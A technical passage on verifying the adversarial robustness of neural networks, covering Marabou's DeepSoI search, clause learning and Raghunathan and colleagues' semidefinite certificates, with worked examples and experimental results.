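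A linear program cannot minimise this sum directly because each term contains a "min". But the sum becomes linear if we choose in advance which of the two expressions inside the "min" to use for each neuron. Wu and colleagues call such a set of choices a phase pattern. There are 2ⁿ patterns for n neurons, so DeepSoI moves among them at random, with a higher probability of moving to those with a smaller minimum sum.

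A small network with one input x between −1 and 1 illustrates the procedure. Neuron p receives x, neuron q receives x − 0.5, and the output is pᶠ − 2qᶠ. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A query for an output of at least 0.4 is therefore SAT, and a query for at least 0.6 is UNSAT. The relaxation alone cannot determine either answer because it allows outputs up to 0.75.

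| Phase pattern | Cost to minimise | Lowest cost, output ≥ 0.4 | Lowest cost, output ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inactive | pᶠ + qᶠ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| p inactive, q active | pᶠ + (qᶠ − x + 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| p active, q inactive | (pᶠ − x) + qᶠ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both active | (pᶠ − x) + (qᶠ − x + 0.5) | 0 | 0.1 |

For the first query, suppose the linear solver returns x = −0.2, pᶠ = 0.4 and qᶠ = 0. These values satisfy all the linear constraints, but p should output 0. Both neurons have negative inputs, so DeepSoI starts from the pattern "both inactive", whose lowest cost is 0.4. It then picks a neuron at random and flips its term. If it picks p, the lowest cost falls to 0, for instance at x = 0.4, and the answer is SAT.

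Flipping q instead would raise the cost to 0.5. DeepSoI always accepts a flip that lowers the cost, and accepts one that raises it by d with probability exp(−βd). Wu and colleagues set β to 10, so DeepSoI accepts a rise of 0.1 about 37% of the time and a rise of 0.5 less than 1% of the time. Without these occasional increases, the search could get stuck at a pattern whose neighbours are all worse.

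In the second query, no pattern reaches 0. With two neurons, one could try all four patterns and conclude UNSAT, but with hundreds of neurons there are too many patterns to try. DeepSoI therefore stops after a set number of rejected flips (two in the 2022 experiments), and Marabou splits on a neuron.

Marabou also uses the flips to choose that neuron. Each time DeepSoI proposes to flip a neuron, it records the absolute change in cost that the flip would cause and averages this with the neuron's earlier record, which starts at 0. Wu and colleagues call the result the neuron's pseudo-impact. Suppose the search for the second query starts from "p active, q inactive". Flipping q would leave the cost at 0.1, so q's pseudo-impact stays at 0. Flipping p would raise the cost by 0.5, so p's pseudo-impact becomes 0.25, and Marabou splits on p. If p is inactive, the output cannot exceed 0. If p is active,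 pᶠ equals x, and the relaxation limits the output to 0.5. Both branches fail without a split on q. Near the top of the search tree, Marabou has too few records to rely on, so it uses a fixed order.

The 2024 paper justifies the change partly by proving that DeepSoI converges to a solution if one exists. That guarantee holds only in the limit, with no time bound, so it means little for a search that stops after two rejections. Marabou is complete because it splits cases, and the experiments are a better argument for DeepSoI than the proof.

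In 2022 Wu and colleagues ran 990 queries, each with a one-hour limit, on image classifiers and on networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway. Every configuration started from the same bounds.

| Configuration | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Linear relaxation and splitting, no cost function | 463 |
| The same, with DeepSoI | 711 |
| DeepSoI, splitting by pseudo-impact | 730 |
| Mixed-integer encoding | 673 |
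| ERAN, a rival verifier (its better configuration) | 663 |

The cost function increased the number of queries solved by 248, and the new splitting rule by only 19. The previous section suggested that a crude encoding may have held Gurobi back in the Reluplex experiments. Here, a mixed-integer encoding solved far more queries than plain splitting. It solved only 57 fewer than the best configuration overall, and more than that configuration on four of the eleven networks. In a separate comparison with ERAN, with two threads each, DeepSoI's advantage was mostly on satisfiable queries, as one would expect from a method that looks for counterexamples. Wu and colleagues left out verifiers that run on graphics processors because their own program did not use one.

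### Relaxation inside the exact search

DeepSoI starts only after the network-level reasoner has tightened the bounds. This component grew out of the 2019 version's expressions in x. It offers seven methods and by default runs DeepPoly, also known as CROWN, which is a form of bound propagation.

Bound propagation keeps one line above and one below each neuron's output. To bound the network's output, it replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with the appropriate line, then does the same for the layer before, until only the inputs remain. In the network above, the upper line for p is (x + 1)/2 and the lower line for q can be 0, so the output is at most (x + 1)/2, which is at most 1. The linear program gave 0.75 because it could use both of q's lower lines, 0 and x − 0.5, at once. Propagation is somewhat less precise than the linear program but faster, because it needs only substitutions.

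The speed matters because Marabou repeats the calculation whenever the search reaches a new state. Each split narrows the range of some neurons, which brings the lines closer to the true function. The new bounds may then fix the state of more neurons or rule out the whole branch.

Convex relaxation, which Raghunathan and colleagues offered as an alternative to exact search, has thus become part of it. When the bound is too loose, a stand-alone certificate leaves the query undecided, while Marabou splits the query into cases and computes tighter bounds, which takes more time.

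Marabou's relaxations remain simpler than a semidefinite one. They enclose each ReLU separately, so they miss some constraints between neurons. Wu and colleagues noted that DeepSoI could use any sound convex relaxation, which would include semidefinite ones, but their implementation uses linear programs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds joint bounds on several neurons to Marabou, but only for a selected subset, since doing so for all of them would take a lot of computation. The bounds were tighter, but computing them slowed down the simpler queries, and the experiments covered only networks for handwritten digits.

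### The rest of version 2.0

Several of the other changes reduce the work Marabou does at each split. Before the search, a preprocessor simplifies the query and gives each ReLU an extra variable a = vᶠ − vᵇ, which is never negative. To make the neuron active, the search sets the upper bound of a to 0, which forces vᶠ = vᵇ. To make the neuron inactive, it sets the upper bound of vᶠ to 0. A split now changes only bounds, whereas before it added equations and made the simplex engine rebuild its tableau. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the engine's running time by more than half. Marabou also no longer has to store a copy of the tableau at every split.

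Version 2.0 handles more than ten kinds of nonlinear function. Some, such as sigmoid and tanh, have no straight pieces to split on. For these two, Marabou bounds the curve with straight lines, looks for a solution, and adds lines where that solution departs from the curve.

Gurobi, a competitor in the Reluplex experiments, is now an optional back end. It can solve the linear programs inside DeepSoI, as it did in the 2022 experiments, and some of the slower bound-tightening methods require an outside solver like it. Marabou can also tighten the bounds and then hand Gurobi the entire query as a mixed-integer program. Wu and colleagues included this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries. Gurobi is commercial software, so Marabou also runs without it. A second parallel mode uses DeepSoI's randomness by running the same query on every processor, each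 with a different random seed.

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four earlier applications, including robot navigation and image recognition. Each run was limited to one core and one hour, and used no outside solver. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version.

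These are large improvements, but the test compares Marabou only with an earlier version of itself, on problems to which people had already applied Marabou. The test also does not separate the effect of DeepSoI from the effects of better bounds and splits that take less computation. The annual competition compares Marabou with other tools, and it came second there in 2023.

### Remembering why a branch failed

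In 2024 Wu and colleagues were still working on clause learning, a technique behind much of the success of modern SAT solvers (programs that determine whether a formula made only of true-or-false variables can be satisfied). When a branch fails, the solver records a short rule, called a clause, that excludes the combination of choices responsible, and applies it throughout the rest of the search. Reluplex already had backjumping, which uses the cause of a failure only once, to determine how far to backtrack.

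The clause should mention as few choices as possible. Take the query "can the output reach 0.6?" again, and suppose the search has made q inactive and then p inactive. The branch fails because the output is pᶠ − 2qᶠ, which can't be positive when p is inactive, since pᶠ is then 0 and qᶠ is never negative. This holds whether or not q is active, so the clause can be "p must be active" instead of "p or q must be active". When the search moves to the branch where q is active, the shorter clause fixes p at once, while the longer one is already satisfied and doesn't restrict p.

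*Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get such clauses from Marabou's proofs. When a linear problem has no solution, some weighted sum of its equations contradicts the bounds on the variables, and Marabou can record the weights. The algorithm finds which of the bounds used in the contradiction come from a neuron's state, and includes only those neurons in the clause. If the contradiction relies on a bound that Marabou derived earlier, the algorithm traces that bound back in the same way. A standard SAT solver, CaDiCaL, stores the clauses and chooses the splits.

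They first tested this on 2,340 queries about robot navigation. On the 214 unsatisfiable ones, Marabou without clause learning took 8.3 seconds on average. Clauses that listed every choice on the failed branch cut this to 3.2 seconds, and the proof-based clauses reduced it further. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how the SAT solver searches, including its frequent restarts, and less from the short clauses. Satisfiable queries already took a small fraction of a second and became slightly slower.

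Isac and colleagues tested the 2026 version of the work, now a program called PICID, on four sets of competition problems. On unsatisfiable queries, they report that it was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same standard format. By their averages, it was about 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast as Marabou using its own proof format, which takes less computation to produce. On the 180 aircraft queries, Marabou in proof mode solved 127, PICID 137, and PICID with split-and-conquer 155. NeuralSAT, a rival verifier that also learns clauses, solved all 180.

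Isac and colleagues attribute the gap to PICID's lack of DeepPoly-style bound propagation, which they had to leave out because its steps are hard to turn into checkable proofs. Their baseline also lacked it, so the results do not show how much clause learning would add to the full version of Marabou.

A second project, described in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), keeps clauses from one query to the next. Users often run a series of similar queries, for example repeating a robustness query with different limits ε to find the largest safe perturbation of an image. If a combination of neuron states is impossible for every input within 0.05 of the image, it is also impossible within 0.03. Clauses therefore carry over from a larger region to a smaller one inside it, but not the other way. The method records the choices on a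 failed branch and needs no proof, so it can be added to any branch-and-bound verifier.

On 1,000 handwritten digits, this reduced the average time for finding the safe limit from 316 to 234 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Marabou found the limit before time ran out for 185 digits, up from 160, but more than four in five remained unsolved. The speed-up was larger, 1.92 times, on 491 queries about a spacecraft-docking controller. Marabou had to divide these queries by input range, and each part can inherit all the clauses of the query it came from because it lies inside that query. In a third task, finding the smallest set of pixels that determines a classification, the final sets were hardly smaller than before.

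### Who maintains Marabou

Marabou is no longer mainly a Stanford project. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists the Marabou team as Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett at Stanford and Guy Katz at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Wu has since moved to Amherst College. *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) includes both clause-learning papers. Katz and Wu co-wrote both, and Barrett co-wrote the first.

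Omri Isac, of Katz's group in Jerusalem, taught Marabou at a workshop in July 2026. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) describes a search loop that solves the linear part, checks the activation functions, and splits if any of them fails. The current code is in a public GitHub repository under the name NeuralNetworkVerification, with a licence that lets anyone use and change it.

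## The first semidefinite certificate: a bound trained with the network

Reluplex and Marabou verify networks whose weights are already fixed. Raghunathan and colleagues wanted a bound that they could recompute thousands of times during training and lower by adjusting the weights. Their first certificate bounds how steeply the network's output can change, and it works only for networks with one hidden layer.

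### Lower and upper bounds as training targets

Adversarial training reduces the network's loss, a measure of how badly it does on the training images, under one particular attack. The optimiser can lower this loss by making the network more robust or by making the attack worse at finding harmful perturbations.

The second outcome was common with the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that computes the gradient of the loss at the original image and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. No attack does better on a linear classifier. Training a neural network against it, however, can produce an output that barely changes right around each training image but changes sharply a short distance away. The gradient at the image then does not reliably show which nearby perturbations are harmful, but stronger attacks still find them. Researchers call this gradient masking,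 and Raghunathan and colleagues list several published defences with this problem.

An upper bound reverses this incentive. Where the bound is loose, the training target is higher than it should be, so the optimiser tends to move towards networks on which the bound is tight. However, a loose bound also penalises networks that are in fact robust. In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) point out that training against a loose estimate of a network's steepness restricts the network heavily and can make it much less accurate.

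### From the margin to the gradient

Let f(x) be the margin of a wrong class over the correct class, which the attacker wants to make positive. For a linear classifier, f(x) is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The best attack raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. This increases the margin by exactly ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values.

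In a neural network the gradient ∇f plays the part of the weights, but it varies from one input to another. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore follow the straight line from the original image x̄ to the perturbed image x. The change in the margin is the slope added up along this line, and at each point z on the line the slope contributes at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient there. The whole line lies in the permitted region, so

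f(x) ≤ f(x̄) + ε · max ‖∇f(z)‖₁ over all z within ε of x̄.

This is a true upper bound, unlike the estimate that uses only the gradient at x̄. But computing it still requires a search over all the points in the region.

With one hidden layer, the gradient has a simple form. Let Wⱼ be the list of weights going into hidden neuron j, and let vⱼ be the weight from that neuron to the wrong class minus its weight to the correct class. Then

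∇f(z) = s₁v₁W₁ + … + sₙvₙWₙ,

where sⱼ is the derivative of the ReLU, equal to 1 if neuron j is active at z and 0 if it is inactive. The input z affects the gradient only through these derivatives. The next step is to let each sⱼ take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not some input produces that combination. The point z then disappears from the problem, and so do the image x̄ and the network's biases.

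For example, take a network with two inputs whose margin is f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its gradient is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂), which is (2, 0) when both neurons are active and (1, 1) when only the first is. The ℓ1 norm is 2 in both cases, and no other choice of s₁ and s₂ gives a larger norm. For x̄ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, the bound on the margin is therefore 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The input (1, 0) gives a margin of 2, so the bound is tight here.

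Freeing the derivatives can loosen the bound, however. The one-input network that illustrated DeepSoI outputs ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), so its slope is s₁ − 2s₂. The bound allows s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, which gives a slope of −2. No input can produce that combination, because the second neuron is active only when x exceeds 0.5, and the first is then active too. The real slope is never steeper than 1 in either direction, so the bound is twice as high as it needs to be.

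### The quadratic problem and its relaxation

The ℓ1 norm of a vector g is the largest value of t₁g₁ + … + t_d g_d when each tᵢ lies between −1 and 1, because the best tᵢ simply matches the sign of gᵢ. The steepest possible gradient is therefore

G = max Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢ Wⱼᵢ vⱼ sⱼ, with each tᵢ in [−1, 1] and each sⱼ in [0, 1].

Every term multiplies one unknown t by one unknown s, so the problem is quadratic. The maximum occurs where every sⱼ is either 0 or 1, but 500 hidden neurons allow 2⁵⁰⁰ such choices. Raghunathan and colleagues noted that the problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Wang and colleagues later proved that computing G is also hard, even to within some fixed small percentage of the true value.

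In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson had shown that a semidefinite program gives a good approximation to MAXCUT, and the certificate borrows their method. First, the substitution sⱼ = (1 + rⱼ)/2 puts every unknown on the same scale, from −1 to 1. The number 1 and all the t's and r's then go into a single list y, and the objective becomes ¼ yᵀMy, where the matrix M contains only products of the network's weights. (The matrix printed in the 2018 paper pairs the constant 1 with the r's where the algebra requires the t's. Wang and colleagues give a consistent version.)

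Next, let P be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is yᵢyⱼ. The objective is a weighted sum of the entries of P, so it is linear in P. Any P that comes from a list y has no negative eigenvalues, and its diagonal entries are squares of numbers between −1 and 1, so they are at most 1. The relaxation keeps these two conditions and drops the requirement that P come from a single list of numbers. What remains is a semidefinite program:

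G_SDP = ¼ max Σᵢⱼ MᵢⱼPᵢⱼ, where P has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1.

The relaxation in effect replaces each number in y with an arrow of length at most 1, and each product of two numbers with the dot product of their arrows. Numbers equal to 1 or −1 correspond to arrows that all lie along one line, but the relaxed problem also allows other angles. In the two-input network, the best arrangement places the two neurons' arrows at 45 degrees on either side of the arrow for the constant 1. This arrangement corresponds to no real state of the neurons, and it gives G_SDP = 1 + √2, or about 2.41, compared with a true G of 2.

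Wang and colleagues bounded this gap by proving that G_SDP is always less than 1.783 times G. The factor comes from an inequality that Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s. Raghunathan and colleagues had offered the relaxation without any such guarantee. For a closely related matrix problem, a widely used conjecture in complexity theory implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor than this relaxation does.

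### One program for each pair of classes

An image x̄ is certified if f(x̄) + ε·G_SDP < 0 for every wrong class. G_SDP depends only on the weights, so the same value applies to every image.

The ten classes of handwritten digits form 45 pairs, and each pair needs only one semidefinite program because swapping the two classes reverses the sign of M, and reversing the sign of every t restores the original value. A method that bounds each image separately needs nine bounds per image, or 90,000 for the 10,000 test images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Once the 45 values are known, certifying an image requires running the network on it once and comparing nine numbers. The same values work for every ε. If the correct class leads by 3 points and G_SDP is 20, the certificate holds for any perturbation below 3/20 = 0.15. An exact verifier needs repeated queries to find a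 safe limit.

The programs are large. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and the networks in the experiments had 500 hidden neurons. Together with the constant 1, these give P 1,285 rows and columns, or about 826,000 different entries. A standard solver took roughly 10 minutes for each pair of classes and around 8 hours for a whole network. That is acceptable for a single check after training, but too slow to repeat during training, which changes the weights many thousands of times.

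### The dual and the training objective

The way around this is to use the dual problem. Every semidefinite program that maximises something has a dual, a companion problem that minimises something else, and every value the dual can take is an upper bound on the original maximum. Here D is the number of rows of M, and the dual has one variable aᵢ ≥ 0 for each row. For any choice of these variables,

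4·G_SDP ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(a)) + a₁ + … + a_D,

where diag(a) is the matrix with the a's on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, or 0 if all its eigenvalues are negative.

The proof splits M into M − diag(a) and diag(a), which splits the objective into two parts. The part from diag(a) is the sum of the terms aᵢPᵢᵢ, which is at most the sum of the a's because no diagonal entry of P exceeds 1. The part from M − diag(a) is at most that matrix's largest eigenvalue times the sum of the diagonal entries of P, and that sum is at most D. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, this part is at most 0.

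In the two-input network, D is 5. Setting every a to 0 gives a valid but loose bound of 3.06 on the steepness. The best choice of the a's lowers it to 2.41, the value of the semidefinite program itself. A poor choice loosens the bound but leaves it valid, so the optimiser never has to solve the dual exactly during training.

Raghunathan and colleagues therefore treat the a's as extra parameters and train them together with the weights. Their objective is

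classification loss + Σ μ · [D · λ⁺(M − diag(a)) + a₁ + … + a_D],

where the sum runs over the 45 pairs of classes, each with its own M and its own a's. The number μ sets how much weight a pair receives. The first part of the objective pushes the correct class further ahead on the training images, and the second part makes the margins less steep. Both improve the certificate.

The slowest operation is finding the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, which the optimiser uses to update the weights. The Lanczos algorithm does this by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, which is far quicker than solving a semidefinite program. To save more time, each training step picks one class at random and updates only the nine pairs that include it.

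The choice of μ also made a difference. Raghunathan and colleagues first gave all 45 pairs the same weight. They noticed that some pairs were the weakest point of the certificate much more often than others, so every 20 passes through the training data they reset each pair's weight in proportion to how often it was the weakest point. The resulting network had a better certificate and a lower error under attack. The bounds produced during training were very close to those from solving the semidefinite programs fully, so the researchers could track the certified error as training went on.

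### Results on handwritten digits

At ε = 0.1, the network trained this way misclassified 4.2% of the unperturbed MNIST test images, and the certificate proved that no attack could raise the error above 35%. The PGD attack, run five times per image from random starting points, raised the error to about 16% (15% in one of the paper's tables). The worst-case error therefore lay between about 16% and 35%.

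Raghunathan and colleagues also trained four other networks of the same size: one in the ordinary way, one against the PGD attack, and two with penalties on different measures of the weight matrices' overall size. PGD caused error rates above 35% on the last two, while no attack could exceed 35% on the certified network, so the certificate was a better training target than small weights alone. It also gave a tighter bound than the two derived from those measures of weight size. For the two-input network, the better of those two bounds the steepness at 2.83, compared with 2.41 from the semidefinite program.

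The network trained against PGD had the lowest error under that attack, 11%, so it appeared to be more robust than the certified network. The semidefinite bound for it took 8 hours to compute and was still too high to prove anything useful. Unless a network had been trained with the bound, the certificate could not distinguish one that was probably robust from one that was not.

Raghunathan and colleagues also asked how much robustness their method had given up. Their own PGD-trained network, which had only one hidden layer, reached a worst error of 11% at ε = 0.1, not far below the certified network's 16%. A deeper convolutional network, trained against PGD by other researchers, had also shown a worst error of 11%, but at ε = 0.3. Raghunathan's team concluded that the small depth of their networks explained most of the gap between them and the deeper one. This is a reasonable inference about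 error under attack, but it leaves open how close the certified network's true worst-case error is to its certified bound of 35%.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) later narrowed that down with an exact solver. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, they used a tight mixed-integer encoding to check the same network on each test image, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. They found adversarial examples for 14.36% of the images (counting those the network already misclassified) and proved all but 30.81% safe. Their attacker was slightly weaker because perturbed pixels had to stay between black and white, which may be why 14.36% is below the original PGD result.

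The exact solver ran out of time on about 16% of the images, but the semidefinite certificate had already proved 372 of these safe. Counting an image as safe if either method proves it lowers the upper limit on the error to about 27%. At least 7 or 8 percentage points of the certified 35% therefore came from looseness in the bound. The looseness probably accounts for more, since the second semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues later showed that the same network's error was no more than 20% on a sample of 1,000 images.

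### The cross-test with Wong and Kolter

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University were working on the same problem at the same time. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), they also trained networks to minimise a provable upper bound, but used a linear relaxation that bounds each ReLU with the same sloping lines as the Planet verifier. They too avoided solving the relaxation during training. Any point that satisfies the constraints of the dual linear program gives a valid bound, and they computed a good bound with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network.

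The two groups exchanged results on networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues reported the following errors at ε = 0.1:

| Network | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained with the linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound was useful on the network trained with it and practically worthless on the other. Neither network was clearly better. The one trained with the linear bound had the stronger guarantee, but the other held up better against the attack that was tried. Wong and Kolter found a similar trade-off with networks this small. Their certified error was lower, but their ordinary error was higher. Both groups suggested combining the methods.

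The two-input network shows that the two bounds can be loose in opposite circumstances. Around x̄ = (0, 0) with ε = 1, both neurons can switch between active and inactive. The straight lines that bound each ReLU are loose there, so the linear relaxation allows a margin of 3, while the semidefinite bound is 2.41 and the true maximum is 2. Around x̄ = (−3, 0) with the same ε, both neurons are inactive throughout the region, so the margin is always 0, and the linear relaxation gives exactly that. The semidefinite bound is still 2.41 because it uses the steepest gradient found anywhere, even where the network is flat.

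The trained networks are consistent with this. In their second paper, Raghunathan and colleagues counted the hidden neurons that could switch state within the permitted perturbation of a typical image. About 20% could switch in the network trained with the linear bound, compared with 75% in the one trained with the semidefinite bound. Training with the linear bound seems to have kept neurons from switching, which does not tighten the semidefinite bound. Training with the semidefinite bound kept the gradient small everywhere, even far from any image, which is not necessary for robustness on real images.

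Measurements by Wang and colleagues support the view that most of the trouble comes from this global gradient and relatively little from the semidefinite relaxation. On a digit network with 16 hidden neurons, they tried every pattern of active and inactive neurons and found a maximum gradient norm of 175. The semidefinite program gave a bound of 185, only 6% higher, while multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices gave 579. With 256 hidden neurons they could no longer try every pattern, but the steepest gradient among 200,000 random inputs had a norm of 307, against a semidefinite bound of 425. Gradients nearly as steep as the bound therefore do occur, but at random inputs that look nothing like digits, and a certificate for a particular image need not account for them. A tighter relaxation of the same quadratic problem could not have removed this weakness.

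### Why the method stops at one hidden layer

Wong and Kolter's method had the clear advantage of also working on deep and convolutional networks. On a convolutional network with four layers of weights, they certified an error of at most 5.82% at ε = 0.1, with an error of 1.80% on unperturbed images. They thought the semidefinite method's much weaker 35% was probably due to its restriction to shallow, fully connected networks. The cross-test supports this, because on networks of equal size the certified errors were 26% for their method and 35% for the semidefinite one. Most of the gap between 5.82% and 35% therefore came from the kind of network.

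The bound is limited to networks with one hidden layer because of how it is derived. In such a network, each term of the gradient contains one ReLU derivative, and multiplying it by a sign t gives a product of two unknowns. With a second hidden layer, each path from input to output passes through two neurons, so each term contains two derivatives as well as the sign. The problem is then cubic, and a matrix of pairwise products cannot express it directly. Raghunathan and colleagues wrote in the 2018 paper that they were already extending their approach to deeper networks. The relaxation they published that November handles deeper networks by bounding the values of the neurons instead of the gradient.

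Other researchers continued to work on the gradient. The steepest rate at which a function can change is called its Lipschitz constant, and *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) treats the 2018 certificate as an early semidefinite method for estimating it. The best-known successor is LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. It measures perturbations by their ℓ2 length and handles many layers by placing a quadratic constraint on how much each neuron's output can change with its input. Wang and colleagues showed that for one hidden layer, LipSDP is the dual of a relaxation very similar to Raghunathan and colleagues'. They used the same idea to extend the ℓ∞ version to deeper networks.

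Depth makes the estimates much less precise. On an eight-layer digit network, the semidefinite bound on the steepest gradient was 8,327, while the steepest gradient found by sampling was 1,131. The bound was still far tighter than the 82 million given by the simplest method, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP is also still too slow to scale well to the deep and wide networks that people use in practice, and the faster alternatives generally give up some of its precision.

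## The second semidefinite certificate: bounds for networks trained by other means

In November 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues published a relaxation that bounds neuron values within the permitted region, so steep gradients far from any image no longer loosen the bound. They tested it only on networks trained without taking it into account.

### ReLU as three conditions

A number z is the ReLU of x exactly when

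z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0.

The equation leaves two possible values, z = 0 and z = x, and the inequalities pick the larger one. The limits on an input also have a quadratic form. A number x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or

x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

The margin of a wrong class is linear in the last hidden layer, so it can be maximised using only linear and quadratic constraints. This formulation is exact, and the problem is still as hard as before.

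The relaxation then takes the same step as the first certificate, using a matrix P that holds all products of two entries from a list, which here contains the number 1, the inputs and the hidden neurons. The condition z(z − x) = 0, for example, requires the entry for z² to equal the entry for xz. A matrix built from a single list has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row. The relaxation drops the rank-one requirement and instead requires only that P have no negative eigenvalues and that its entry for 1 × 1 equal 1.

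We can again picture each quantity as an arrow and each entry of P as the dot product of two arrows. The constant 1 is an arrow e of length 1. The value of any other quantity is the projection of its arrow on e, and the entry for its square is the arrow's squared length. In an actual state of the network, all arrows lie along e, but the relaxation lets them point in other directions.

The condition z² = xz makes the arrow z perpendicular to z − x, so the tip of z lies on a sphere that has the arrow x as its diameter. The highest value that z can take on this sphere is

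(value of x + length of x) / 2.

This bound equals ReLU(x) when x lies along e, but it is too high when x leans away from e, because the arrow's length then exceeds the size of its value. For example, an arrow with value 0 and length 1 allows an output of 0.5, while the true output is 0. The relaxation is therefore tighter when the constraints keep the arrows short.

For a single ReLU, the linear relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite one. If the input x ranges from −1 to 3, then at x = 0 the linear relaxation allows outputs up to 0.75, while the semidefinite relaxation allows outputs up to √3/2, or about 0.87. The semidefinite relaxation can be tighter only when several neurons share inputs.

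### Two neurons bounded together

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrated this with the two-input network from the previous section, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose output is z₁ + z₂. Both inputs range from −ε to ε. The true maximum output is 2ε, which the network reaches at x₁ = ε.

The linear relaxation encloses each neuron separately. Each neuron's input ranges from −2ε to 2ε, so the sloping line limits its output to half its input plus ε. At x₁ = ε and x₂ = 0, both neurons can output 1.5ε, and the bound is 3ε.

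The semidefinite relaxation reaches its maximum when x₁ points along e and x₂ is perpendicular to it, both with length ε. The value of x₂ is then 0 although its square is ε², which is impossible for a real number. The arrows x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have value ε and length √2·ε, so each neuron can output (1 + √2)ε/2, and the total is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. No other arrangement gives a larger total, because the squared lengths of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ add up to twice the sum of the squared lengths of x₁ and x₂, which is at most 4ε². At that limit, lengthening one of the two arrows shortens the other. The linear relaxation has no such constraint.

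The semidefinite bound is low enough to prove that the output cannot reach 2.5ε, but the linear bound is not. The output cannot reach 2.2ε either, but neither bound is low enough to prove this.

Splitting into cases answers the 2.2ε question. If both neurons are active, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. If only one is active, the output is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2ε. If neither is active, the output is 0. An exact verifier would report UNSAT after checking at most four cases.

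The comparison changes when the region moves away from the origin. The table below gives the maximum of z₁ + z₂ for ε = 1 around three centres.

| Centre of the region | True maximum | Linear relaxation | Second semidefinite bound | First certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| (5, 0) | 12 | 12 | 12.08 | 12.41 |
| (−3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.41 |

Around (5, 0) both neurons are active throughout the region, so the linear relaxation treats them as linear functions and is exact. The semidefinite relaxation still allows x₂ to point away from e. If x₁ has length 6 along e and x₂ has length 1 perpendicular to it, the arrows x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have length √37, or about 6.08. Each neuron can then output about 6.04 instead of 6, which gives a bound of 6 + √37, or about 12.08. The first certificate gives a looser bound of 12.41, because it adds its bound on the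 steepest gradient, 2.41, to the value of 10 at the centre. Around (−3, 0), where both neurons are inactive, the new bound is also slightly loose, but it is much closer to the true value than the first certificate's bound.

So neither the linear nor the semidefinite relaxation is always tighter. The problem in the last two rows is easy to fix. If simple bounds already show that a neuron is active or inactive, a program can replace its ReLU with a linear equation before building the matrix. More generally, a program can impose both sets of constraints at once. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* adds linear constraints to a semidefinite relaxation in this way, which raised the share of certified cases from 35% to 70% on handwritten-digit networks with about 1,000 neurons.

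### A gap that grows with the network

The difference between 2.41ε and 3ε is modest, but Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it can become much larger. Take one hidden layer with d inputs and m neurons. Choose every input weight at random to be 1 or −1, let each input range from −1 to 1, and let the output be the sum of the hidden neurons. Their Proposition 1 then gives

linear bound ≥ md/2,

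semidefinite bound ≤ γ(m√d + d√m),

where γ is a fixed constant. The first inequality always holds, and the second holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−(d + m)). If m and d are equal, the ratio between the two bounds grows at least in proportion to √d.

In the linear half of the proof, each neuron's input ranges from −d to d, so its sloping line allows an output of d/2 even when all the network's inputs are 0. The outputs of m neurons can therefore total md/2.

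For the semidefinite half, let S be the sum of the squared lengths of the hidden neurons' arrows. The ReLU constraint says that each squared length equals the dot product of that neuron's arrow with the weighted sum it receives. Adding these equations over all neurons gives

S ≤ ‖W‖ · √d · √S,

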